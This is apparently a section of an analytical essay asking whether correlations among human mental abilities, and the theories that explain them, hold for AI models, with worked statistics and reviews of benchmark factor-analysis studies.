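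A normal curve also leaves out small groups of people whose abilities relate to one another differently. Savants, the extreme case, have one outstanding skill, such as naming the weekday of any date, alongside serious difficulties in everyday life, often because of a developmental condition or a brain injury. Their skills tend to be much narrower than writing olympiad proofs, so they are not a close comparison for medallists, but they show that a person can perform exceptionally in one area while lacking ordinary competence in others.

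Even a small group of this kind could change the failure rate a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people with a medallist's mathematical skill belonged to a group in which only half could do the ordinary task, and that the formula held for the other 99%. The overall chance of competence would fall only to about 99.5%, but failures would be about twenty times as common as the formula predicts, and about 95% of them would come from the small group.

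## Why human abilities correlate, and whether the same causes act in AI

Psychologists agree that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but after more than a century they still disagree about why. The cause matters for premise 2, that abilities correlate in AI systems as they do in people, because a correlation found among people is a good guide to AI systems only if the same cause, or one with the same effect, also operates in them.

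Whatever makes human abilities correlate must vary between people. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no *g*, because there would be nobody left to differ from.

### A single underlying cause

Spearman thought that every mental test draws on one general resource, which he later called mental energy. People with more of it would do better on every test, which would explain why all the tests correlate. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who long defended *g*, proposed that it reflects the speed of mental operations, which would affect every process in the brain. He denied that *g* was itself a mental process such as learning or memory. Other researchers have suggested that *g* reflects the efficiency of nerve transmission, brain size, or working memory (the ability to hold information in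 mind while using it).

Some of the best evidence for a single cause comes from comparing general factors from different sets of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research that found correlations above 0.95 between such factors, even though psychologists had assembled the sets independently. One would expect such high correlations if every set measured the same thing. They aren't conclusive, though, because broad sets of tests would also rank people alike if each covered a large sample of separate abilities.

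The main objection is that nobody has found the cause. One promising candidate is the condition of the brain's white matter, the wiring that connects its regions, but Kovacs and Conway note that it explains only 10% of the variance in the general factor. They also point to brain injuries that damage people's spatial abilities and leave their verbal abilities intact, or the reverse. If people used the same ability for both, an injury should not damage one and spare the other. A defender of *g* can reply that the injury destroyed something specific to spatial tests and left the general resource alone. That would reconcile the theory with the injuries, but the general resource would still have no known location in the brain.

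A single cause of this kind in language models would have to be something that differs between them, such as size, because a design they all share can't explain why some score higher than others. This is true even though each model uses one network for every task, which might make a single cause seem more likely than in brains. The same objection applies to Krakauer's suggestion that a general factor would reflect a real shared mechanism if it came from the models' common design.

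Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found that the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a model's network, accounted for about 25% of the variance in the general factor across hundreds of models. Scores rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Parameter count explains more of the variance in the general factor in AI models than white matter does in people, but about three quarters of the variance must come from something else.

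### Sampling from many elements

In 1916, Thomson proposed that test performance depends on many small, independent elements rather than one general resource, so two tests correlate only to the extent that they draw on the same elements.

Suppose there are N elements, and that people's levels on each one vary independently, with a variance of 1. A person's score is the sum of their levels on the elements that the test uses. Test A uses a randomly chosen fraction *p* of the elements, and test B a randomly chosen fraction *q*. The variances of independent quantities add up, so A's scores have a variance of *p*N and B's a variance of *q*N. Because the choices are random, the tests share about *pq*N elements. The covariance of the two scores, which is the average product of their distances from the mean, comes only from the shared elements. Each of these contributes 1, for a total of *pq*N. Dividing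 the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

*pq*N / (√(*p*N) × √(*q*N)) = √(*pq*)

The correlation depends on the fraction of elements each test uses, not on the total number of elements. If both tests use half of the elements, the correlation is 0.5, close to the average of 0.45 to 0.50 that Ilić and Gignac cite for human tests. If both use a tenth, the correlation is 0.1.

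The formula also shows why correlations alone can't distinguish Thomson's explanation from Spearman's. Since √(*pq*) is the product of √*p* and √*q*, Thomson's elements produce the same table of correlations as a single common factor with loadings √*p* and √*q*.

This model unrealistically assumes that an element contributes either fully to a test or not at all. In *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*, McFarland (2012) instead simulated eight independent abilities that could help or hinder each of ten tests to any degree. He drew each ability's weight on each test from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, varied the mean, and rescaled the weights to a common size. At a mean of zero, an ability was as likely to lower a score as to raise it. At higher means, each ability pushed most scores in the same direction. The table gives his averages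 over 100 correlation matrices at each setting, with 2,000 simulated test-takers per matrix.

| Mean of the curve | Average correlation | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.53 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | −0.32 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| 1.8 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.89 |

At the two higher settings, even the lowest correlation was positive on average, although the eight abilities were unrelated. At the highest setting, a common rule for counting factors gave only one factor for 90 of the 100 matrices. McFarland gives freedom from distraction as an example of an ability that should improve performance on most tests and harm it on few or none. A few such abilities would be enough to produce a positive manifold.

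*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) summarises three objections that Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck raised against Thomson's sampling theory. First, some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, though one would expect them to use few elements. Second, some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, brain damage sometimes causes a very specific impairment, although losing elements that many tests use should cause a broad one. A supporter of Thomson can answer the first two objections by saying that a test's appearance is a poor guide to which elements it uses. But without an independent way to count the elements, that answer makes the theory very hard to test.

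The facts and procedures that a language model learns in training are a plausible counterpart to Thomson's elements. For instance, a law exam and a medical exam both require a model to follow long sentences and rule out wrong answers, so getting better at these would raise both scores. But the √(*pq*) result holds only if tests draw on the elements at random. If the olympiad and the follow-up email used entirely separate elements, their correlation would be zero however many elements each used, and extra training on proofs would not improve the email.

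### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and colleagues propose that abilities start out uncorrelated in infancy and become correlated because they help one another develop. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, for example, and better strategies let the child use short-term memory more efficiently. They call this mutualism, the biologists' term for relationships in which species benefit each other, and they adapted their equation from models of animal populations:

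dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left-hand side is the growth rate of ability i, and xᵢ is its current level. The number aᵢ sets how quickly the ability develops. Kᵢ is the level it would reach without help from other abilities, given limits such as the size and speed of the brain systems behind it. The first term on the right is growth that speeds up at first, then slows to zero as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The second term adds up the help from every other ability j. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly j helps i, and the help increases with the levels of both abilities.

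Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

An ability's final level is thus the level it would have reached alone plus the help it gets from the other abilities. The starting level and speed of growth don't affect the final level. This fits the psychologist Nancy Bayley's 1949 finding that children's test scores in their first three years had essentially no correlation with their scores at 18.

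To find out whether mutual help could produce a general factor, van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. They gave every ability its own independent limit Kᵢ and set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. Solving the equation for these values gives

xᵢ = (Kᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

All of a person's abilities include the same sum, so people with a higher sum tend to do better at everything. The formula implies a correlation of 0.51 between any two abilities, and the simulated correlations were close to 0.5. Setting the help between abilities to zero removed the correlations. A single factor fitted the mutualist data well even though the model contains no general resource. One simulated person could do well because of high limits in memory, and another because of high limits in language.

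Mutualism also explains the effects of brain injuries better than sampling does. Two abilities can correlate because one helped the other to develop in childhood, even if adults no longer use them together, so an injury can destroy one and spare the other. The theory's weakness is its flexibility, since sixteen abilities have 240 links between them. Van der Maas and colleagues had neither measured such links nor fitted the model to real test scores. To explain why tests with high loadings on *g* tend to show stronger genetic influence, they also had to add weak genetic correlations between the limits.

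In AI, the counterpart of mutual help is transfer, which researchers can measure by training a model on one task and testing it on another. The equation shows why a correlation can't replace that experiment. Suppose a developer raises the limit on one of the 16 abilities until that ability is 4 standard deviations above its previous level. In the formula, a limit affects its own ability six times as much as it affects any other (1.2 against 0.2), so each of the others rises by only two thirds of a standard deviation. A forecaster who relied on the correlation of 0.51 would expect a rise of about 2 standard deviations. That forecast is too high because the correlation comes from people who differ in all 16 limits, and the developer changed only one.

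### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway keep Thomson's idea of overlap but make it less random. In their process overlap theory, a test requires processes that suit its content, such as verbal or spatial ones, and executive processes, which direct attention, keep a goal in mind and suppress wrong responses. Tests correlate mainly because so many of them need executive processes.

One of their examples is the number series 2, 4, 8, with 9, 12, 14 and 20 as the answer choices. The obvious continuation is 16, which isn't an option, so the test-taker has to suppress it and look for another rule. The gaps could be growing by two each time, which gives 14. Someone who can't suppress 16 will get the question wrong, however good they are at arithmetic.

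In the mathematical version of the theory, a strong process can make up for a weak one of the same type, but verbal skill can't make up for a failure of executive control. The chance of a correct answer is a product:

P(correct) = P(meeting the executive demands) × P(meeting the verbal demands) × …

A person's chance of meeting each demand of a question rises with their ability and falls with the question's difficulty. Someone with a 50% chance of meeting the executive demands and a 90% chance of meeting the verbal ones has a 45% chance of answering correctly. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 50%.

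This bottleneck could explain why test scores correlate more among less able people, as Spearman claimed. If many people in a group can't meet the executive demands, those people fail verbal and spatial questions alike. When nearly everyone can meet them, most of the remaining differences are in verbal and spatial skills. Memory research also supports the theory, since people's scores on verbal and spatial memory tests correlate more strongly when they must do another task while remembering, which takes more executive control.

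Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) argue in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that there are several executive processes and that *g* is not itself a general ability. Their view counters the suspicion that executive control is just *g* under another name. But if a single process accounted for most of the correlation between abilities, it would be hard to distinguish their theory from a single-cause theory. Some commentators also found their theory very similar to Thomson's.

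AI systems may have bottlenecks too, though not necessarily the same ones as humans. Following up on an email can require a system to remember an unanswered message for several days, notice that the reply is late, and act without being asked. If a system rarely manages one of these steps, it will rarely follow up, even if it writes emails well.

Human test scores might never reveal such a bottleneck, as another of Kovacs and Conway's examples shows. Some reasoning puzzles require people to tell colours apart. Almost everyone can, so colour vision has almost no effect on who scores higher. But completely colour-blind people who had worked out the rest of one such puzzle would still have to guess among three answers. Correlations among people are similarly uninformative about any ability that nearly all people have but an AI system may lack.

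### Genes, health and schooling

Abilities can also correlate without sharing any mental processes, because the same influences affect them. Childhood malnutrition could harm both memory and reasoning, and a good school could improve both vocabulary and arithmetic. Several modest influences can add up to a substantial correlation. Suppose the same genes accounted for 20% of the variance in each of two tests, schooling for 15% and health for 10%, and that these influences were independent of one another. If the remaining variance were specific to each test, the scores would correlate at 0.45.

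Van der Maas and colleagues cite twin studies in which genetic differences account for 50 to 80% of the variance in test scores, IQ and *g*, yet researchers have found no single gene that correlates strongly with IQ or *g*. Genes and upbringing are also hard to separate, because people partly choose their surroundings. In a model by William Dickens and James Flynn, people with higher IQs end up in better environments, which raise their IQs further.

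Shared influences don't raise every ability equally. IQ scores have risen from one generation to the next, which psychologists call the Flynn effect. Proposed explanations include better nutrition and more education. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 IQ points per generation on tests of reasoning about abstract patterns, but only 2 or 3 points over half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Yet within a generation, people who are good at pattern tests also tend to have large vocabularies. So even among people, a correlation between two abilities is a poor guide to whether they will improve together.

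Schooling can't be the only cause of general factors, because researchers have also found them in animals. Ilić and Gignac list studies of orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer cites one of mice. A dog could outperform other dogs on every test and still have none of the skills people need for office work, so a general factor in a group implies very little about what its members can do.

AI models often have something like a family background, because developers make many new models by adjusting an existing one, and the new model keeps many of the old one's strengths and gaps. For their strictest sample, Ilić and Gignac discarded 85% of the 3,862 models they had taken from a public repository, mostly for being too similar to others.

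### Causes found only in AI

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, has no close human equivalent. A developer with more of it can train a larger network on more text, which tends to improve performance on many kinds of task. In this respect compute resembles Spearman's mental energy, but developers can choose what to use it on. They use it on everything in the training text during pre-training, and can then use it on mathematics alone during post-training.

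Krakauer notes that language models learn from much the same internet text, which could also make their scores correlate, even without a shared mechanism. Like the models' common design, text that every model has seen can't explain differences between them, but differences in the amount and quality of their training text can. A model trained on more textbooks will probably know more about both law and anatomy, even though knowing law doesn't help with anatomy.

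Developers also work on many skills at once. A company with more money and staff can improve its model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge in the same year, using separate teams and data. Krakauer adds that developers optimise their models for known benchmarks, and the designers of new benchmarks know what current models can do. He finds no such feedback loop in psychological testing.

Scores on different tasks can also correlate across AI models because later models are better. Suppose one team raises a model's mathematics score from 20 to 40, 60 and 80 over four annual releases, while another team, working independently, raises the model's email score from 10 to 15, 20 and 25. The two scores have a correlation of exactly 1 across the four releases. But if the company closed the email team, the mathematics score could keep rising while the email score stayed at 25.

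Krakauer estimated how much of the general factor comes from this trend, using 19 models and five benchmarks. When he removed the part of each score predicted by release date, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so something besides the trend also makes the scores correlate, at least in this small sample. He considers the correlations among models released within months of each other the strongest evidence that the general factor is more than a statistical by-product. But models released around the same time still differ in size and budget, and an increase in either could raise all five scores without improvement in one skill improving another.

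AI correlations may also look stronger than human ones because the tests are more reliable, meaning that less of the variance in scores comes from random error. Unlike people, a language model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired or losing concentration. Ilić and Gignac found a median reliability of 0.97 for their AI tests and suggest that 0.75 to 0.80 is realistic for the parts of a human IQ test. Random error weakens correlations, so two abilities with a true correlation of 0.5 would show a correlation of about 0.49 on tests with a reliability of 0.97, but only 0.40 on tests with a reliability of 0.80.

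### A general factor without human-like links

Compute, training text, developers' effort and the passage of time can all produce a strong general factor in AI scores, because each raises many scores together. Which skills improve together depends on what the text contains and what developers choose to work on. A benchmark's loading on that factor reflects how much its scores gain from these causes. A skill that rarely appears in the training text, and that no team works on, could have a loading near zero even if it has a high loading in people.

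A high loading doesn't show what causes what, either. In another simulation, van der Maas and colleagues gave one of 16 mental processes a strong influence on all the others, and it had the highest loading on the general factor. When they reversed the links, so that the others strongly influenced this process, it still had the highest loading. Mathematics has the highest loading in Ilić and Gignac's analysis of language models. That could mean that better mathematics improves a model's other skills, or that improvements in other skills help its mathematics.

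Some researchers would nevertheless define general intelligence in machines by the correlations between their abilities. Ilić and Gignac describe an earlier proposal, by Gignac and a colleague, that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to a positive manifold across AI systems, whatever their level of ability. Under that definition, a collection of very weak systems could qualify if the systems that did better on one task also did better on the others.

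An olympiad medal is evidence that the system can handle the follow-up email only if whatever raised its olympiad score also raised its ability to handle email. Using a larger network and training it on more text of every kind might well improve both. The extra theorem-proving data that Google DeepMind used to prepare its 2025 olympiad model is much less likely to have helped with email.

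## How strongly abilities correlate across AI systems

Benchmark scores correlate strongly across AI models, usually more strongly than mental-test scores correlate across people. This seems to confirm the statistical half of premise 2, that abilities correlate in AI systems as they do in people, but the correlations depend on which models and tests researchers include, and they may be much weaker among models released around the same time.

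Researchers describe the strength of the pattern either by the average correlation between tests or by the share of variance that the first component or general factor accounts for. The two are closely related. For K tests with an average correlation of r̄, an equally weighted sum of the standard scores captures this share of the total variance:

(1 + (K − 1)r̄) / K

The first principal component weights the tests to explain as much of the variance in scores as possible, so it explains at least as much as an equally weighted average would. If twelve tests have an average correlation of 0.47, which is typical of people, the first component explains at least 51% of the variance. A general factor usually explains somewhat less.

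### The first two studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public set of benchmark results. The models dated from 2020 to early 2023 and ranged from under half a billion parameters to 530 billion. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

A procedure that balances accuracy against simplicity suggested three factors, which Burnell and colleagues interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together these accounted for 82% of the variance. They concluded that language models do not have a monolithic ability.

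Their data also contained a large general dimension. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, but reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.56 across 27 tasks implies that the first component explains at least 58% of the variance.

The three-factor solution was also shaky, because there were barely more models than tasks. It scored 0.70 on a common measure of fit, for which analysts usually want at least 0.95. A second method, better suited to small samples, produced much the same three groups of tasks, which makes the grouping more credible.

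The study also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to do better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), which is harder to reconcile with a single ability. Instruction training may therefore improve one ability and harm another, although the instruction-trained models could also have differed from the rest in other ways.

In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded a much larger sample, the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

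They had expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. That model produced negative variances, which are impossible, and a model with only one factor fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one shared by the knowledge and reading tests.

Three of the 12 tests measured knowledge, covering law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous facts. Scores on these three correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, which made them nearly interchangeable. Such similar tests raise the average correlation, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their tests were less varied than a full human IQ test, with nothing on spatial ability. But the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales are also quite similar to one another, and they correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

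The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two tests made from the same pool of elementary mathematics questions. Models averaged 33% on one and 31% on the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so lucky guesses may have lowered the correlation. A test that is too hard for most models can make two closely related skills look almost separate.

### Larger and more recent samples

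In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. They chose the number of factors using parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than the factors found in random data with the same number of models and tests. The one factor that passed accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it.

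The same researchers gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one part, a set of multiple-choice visual pattern puzzles, correlated with the standard average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true correlation could be considerably higher. Still, the result suggests that a strong general factor across ten popular benchmarks doesn't necessarily extend to a different kind of test.

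Epoch AI has calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore how far apart their scores are. This suits AI benchmarks because scores bunch together as models approach the maximum. The median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and surprisingly little lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

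These figures are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's description gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another, and one passage swaps the two category medians. Some pairs of benchmarks may have had as few as five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median across many pairs varies less by chance than a single pair's correlation, but many pairs involve the same models, so their errors don't fully cancel.

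*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) has the largest sample, with over 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models on six benchmarks. The paper analysed whether each model got each question right, rather than total scores, and compared six possible factor structures. These included a single general factor, six unrelated factors (one per benchmark), and a "bifactor" structure in which every question depends on both a general factor and a factor specific to its benchmark.

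The bifactor structure gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. When compared on pairs of held-back answers, one right and one wrong, it gave the right answer a higher chance of being correct 95% of the time, versus 90% for a single factor. Six unrelated factors also reached 95%, but reproduced the correlations between questions less accurately. Hardy and colleagues therefore found strong evidence for a general factor and for skills it doesn't capture.

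Larger models scored much higher on the general factor. Among the benchmark-specific factors, only the one for MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, also rose substantially with size. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model that accounts for size before estimating abilities. It fitted results from the Open LLM Leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

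Even if Kearns is right, the correlations are real, because the larger models in these collections tended to do better at most things. But a general factor that mainly reflects size helps little when comparing two models of the same size, or when judging a model that improved at mathematics through extra training.

Feats also come from the strongest models, where rankings are least dependable. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor after adjusting for differences such as who had submitted them, and this ranking correlated at 0.86 with the original one. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. Two rankings of thousands of models can therefore correlate highly and still disagree a lot about which ones are best.

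### The Epoch Capabilities Index and its second dimension

A capability index assumes that one number can summarise a model's performance on many benchmarks. Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 41 benchmarks. A simple average would be misleading because few models have been tested on all 41, and older benchmarks become too easy to show differences between newer models. The ECI instead estimates the benchmarks' relative difficulty using models tested on more than one, and it gives a model a higher score for doing well on harder benchmarks.

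Suppose model A scored 60% and model B scored 95% on an old benchmark, and B scored 10% and model C scored 50% on a newer one. A and C share no benchmark, but the index can use B's two scores to estimate how much harder the newer benchmark is. It can then place all three models on one scale, with C at the top and A at the bottom.

This works well only if a single dimension is nearly enough to describe the models. If C did well on the new benchmark because its developer trained it on very similar questions, the index would overestimate its ability at everything else. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, which can show some differences that don't appear in the overall score.

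Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's index score predicts its individual benchmark scores very well. Some of that agreement is built in, because the index is calculated from the same scores. The same is true of the median correlation of 0.90 between the ECI and individual benchmarks, which Epoch AI says is expected. The correlations range from 0.46 to 0.96, so the index summarizes at least one benchmark fairly poorly.

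The essay also describes a component analysis of the scores behind the index, limited to benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, and all the benchmarks had positive weights. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had the highest weight, at 0.30. Among the benchmarks that made up most of the component, FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had the lowest weight, at 0.19.

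The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Its largest positive weights were for benchmarks in which a model has to act over many steps, including The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It had negative weights for two visual benchmarks and for FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, Anthropic's model family, so the essay calls the component "Claudiness".

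Once the general component is set aside, this component contrasts models that do relatively well at simulated office work with those that do relatively well at the hardest mathematics. That is almost exactly the comparison between a follow-up email and an olympiad medal. The evidence is weak, and the essay treats it as a slight sign that gains in one skill don't automatically carry over to others.

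### Why the number of factors varies

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks, including general language understanding, reading long documents, and graduate-level reasoning. This result may be compatible with the studies that found one dominant factor, because the same correlations can often support both descriptions.

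Suppose four tests form two pairs, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair and 0.5 between tests in different pairs. The table shows two ways to describe these correlations.

| Test | General component | Contrast component | Mathematics factor | Language factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Geometry | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Vocabulary | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
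| Reading | 0.84 | −0.45 | 0.28 | 0.91 |
| Share of variance | 70% | 20% | 45% | 45% |

The first description has a large general component and a smaller one that contrasts mathematics with language. The second has two equally large, uncorrelated factors. Both capture 90% of the variance and imply the same correlations between tests, and an analyst can turn one into the other by rotating the axes. Analysts who want to identify separate skills often choose the second description because it ties each factor to a recognisable group of tests.

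The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding how many to keep. In this example, the general component has a variance of 2.8 and the contrast component 0.8. One common rule keeps only components with a variance above 1, the variance of a single standardised test, so it would keep only the general component. A rule that adds components until they capture 85% of the variance would keep both. Maimon and colleagues considered both rules when they settled on eight factors, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues relied on parallel analysis and kept one.

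Maimon and colleagues' finer distinctions seem fairly stable. When they removed a random 30% of the models and repeated the analysis, all eight factors reappeared with only small changes. Some of the factors are weak, though. The task with the highest loading on the social and ethical judgement factor had a loading of 0.38, so the factor accounted for only about 14% of the variance in that task.

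#### The choice of tests

A general factor looks larger when the tests are similar than when they are varied. Ilić and Gignac's tests were all text-based and came mostly from a single collection of exam-style questions. Epoch AI's component analysis also included visual benchmarks and tasks that a model completes by taking actions. If its author standardised the scores before the analysis, a first component that explains about half the variance means that the average correlation was at most just under 0.5. That is roughly the human figure, and much lower than the 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's study.

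Benchmark designers need tasks that are easy to score, so no set of benchmarks is a random sample of what people might want a system to do. A multiple-choice law question is much more likely to appear than a task like following up on an email after several days of silence. A general factor calculated from the available benchmarks therefore can't show how strongly performance on an ordinary task would correlate with it.

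#### The choice of models and near-copies

Including very weak models alongside very strong ones raises the correlations, because the strong ones do better on almost every test. Including near-copies makes a correlation seem better supported than it is. Suppose a sample contains a hundred slight variants of one model and a hundred of another, and the second model is better at both mathematics and law. Mathematics and law scores would have a correlation close to 1 across the 200 models. But the sample would effectively contain only one comparison, between the two original models, and any two models that differ on both tests give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1.

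Many entries on the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues used are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, a problem they call pseudo-replication. They allowed for it in part of their analysis by estimating how much results varied between the people and organisations that submitted the models.

Ilić and Gignac removed near-copies before their analysis, using three increasingly strict filters that left 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. All three samples gave very similar results, so the most obvious duplicates probably didn't produce the general factor. But the strictest filter compared the models' names and parameter counts, so two versions of the same base model could both have stayed in the sample if their names differed enough.

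#### Missing scores

Component analysis needs a complete table of scores, but most models have never been tested on most benchmarks. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. If a model did well on the benchmarks it was tested on, the models most similar to it were probably strong too, so its estimated scores would also be high. This can add a correlation to the data before the analysis begins.

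The alternative is to use only models with complete scores, which can leave a very small sample. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks but had only 42% of the possible entries. His main analysis used five benchmarks and included only the 19 models with scores on all of them. Older models rarely have scores on newer, harder benchmarks, so whichever method researchers choose, the models with the most complete scores may not be typical of the rest.

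### Models released years apart

The largest confound is release date, since later models tend to do better at everything. This inflates correlations between abilities more when the improvement over time is large compared with the differences among models of the same age.

Suppose that two skills have a correlation of ρ among models released in the same year. Both skills also improve from year to year, and this adds T times as much variance to each score as there is within a year. If the two skills improve in step, the correlation across all the models is:

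(T + ρ) / (T + 1)

If ρ is 0.3 and T is 4, the overall correlation is 0.86. Even with no correlation within a year, it would be 0.8.

Epoch AI warns that its rank correlations have this problem. One of its measures, the length of task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in a similar order on almost any benchmark. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

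Krakauer found that a steady improvement over time could predict 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond. If this trend were the only thing connecting the two benchmarks, their scores would still correlate at about 0.58, the square root of 0.47 × 0.72.

After he removed the trend, all ten pairs among his five benchmarks were still positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71. The correlations ranged from 0.47, between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, to 0.90, between GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming benchmark. The first component still captured 77% of the variance.

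His correction assumes that scores rise at a constant rate, but he also found that progress sped up around the middle of 2024. The correction therefore leaves some of the shared improvement in the data, so the corrected correlations may still be too high.

Krakauer took a more direct approach, comparing only models from the same period on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming.

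| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as a sign that abilities began to separate as developers released reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering. That is plausible, because the extra steps help more with competition mathematics than with recalling facts. But when he pooled models from all the periods, the first component still captured about 93% of the variance on the same four benchmarks, so the pooled figure alone would not reveal the apparent change.

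The final period contains only four models, far too few to establish a trend. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so the first component must capture at least a third of the variance. Even random scores for four models on four benchmarks would typically give a first component that captures roughly 60% of it. Krakauer acknowledges that a sample this small can't confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 80% is based on eight and then seven models, so it is a little more informative, but still weak evidence.

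He also looked for specialisation by removing the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations between his five benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, and he took this as evidence of group-level structure beneath the general factor. But the arithmetic of removing the component accounts for almost all of that average. When five tests have nearly equal weights on the first component, removing it forces what remains to sum to about zero. If the remainders are similar in size, their average correlation has to be about −0.25.

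Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic still correlated with programming (0.53). This suggests two groups of skills, though the sample was only 19 models.

Low correlations among models released within a few months of each other wouldn't prove that abilities are separate either. These models often have similar overall ability, so random error and small differences in training make up more of the variation in their scores. If most of them score near the maximum on a benchmark, its correlations with other benchmarks will fall further. Correlations are also lower in narrow samples of people, such as ranked chess players.

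The right correlation depends on the comparison a forecaster wants to make. The pooled correlation describes how two skills have improved together over several years. To compare a new medal-winning model with others of its generation, a forecaster needs the correlation within that generation. In the example above, the pooled correlation was 0.86 and the within-generation correlation was 0.3. Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above its contemporaries in mathematics. Using the pooled correlation, a forecaster would estimate that it is about 1.7 standard deviations above them at the other skill, but the better estimate is 0.6.

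## Why correlated scores do not imply a human-like set of abilities

Strong correlations between scores across models don't support premise 3, that tasks have the same order of difficulty for AI systems as for people, because they don't depend on absolute levels of performance. The model that ranks highest at both mathematics and office work may still be worse at office work than almost any adult.

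Two tests can also rank models identically but suggest very different levels of ability. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on two benchmarks that measure how well a model turns known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on both, but scored 100% on one and 42.4% on the other.

### The calculation for machines

A forecaster can work out a human mathematics medallist's chance of doing an ordinary office task from the correlation between the two abilities and the score the task requires. This works because psychologists set both scales so that the average person scores zero, which means people who are average at mathematics are also average at office work, on average. An AI model's levels of mathematics and office work need not be related in this way.

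Suppose, for illustration, that a model's office skill *y* depends on its mathematical skill *x* as follows, with both measured in human standard deviations from the human average:

*y* = *x* − 6 + *e*

The term *e* is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. If mathematical skill has a standard deviation of 1 across models, the variance of office skill is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the correlation between the two skills is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89. That is much higher than the usual correlation between people's scores on two tests.

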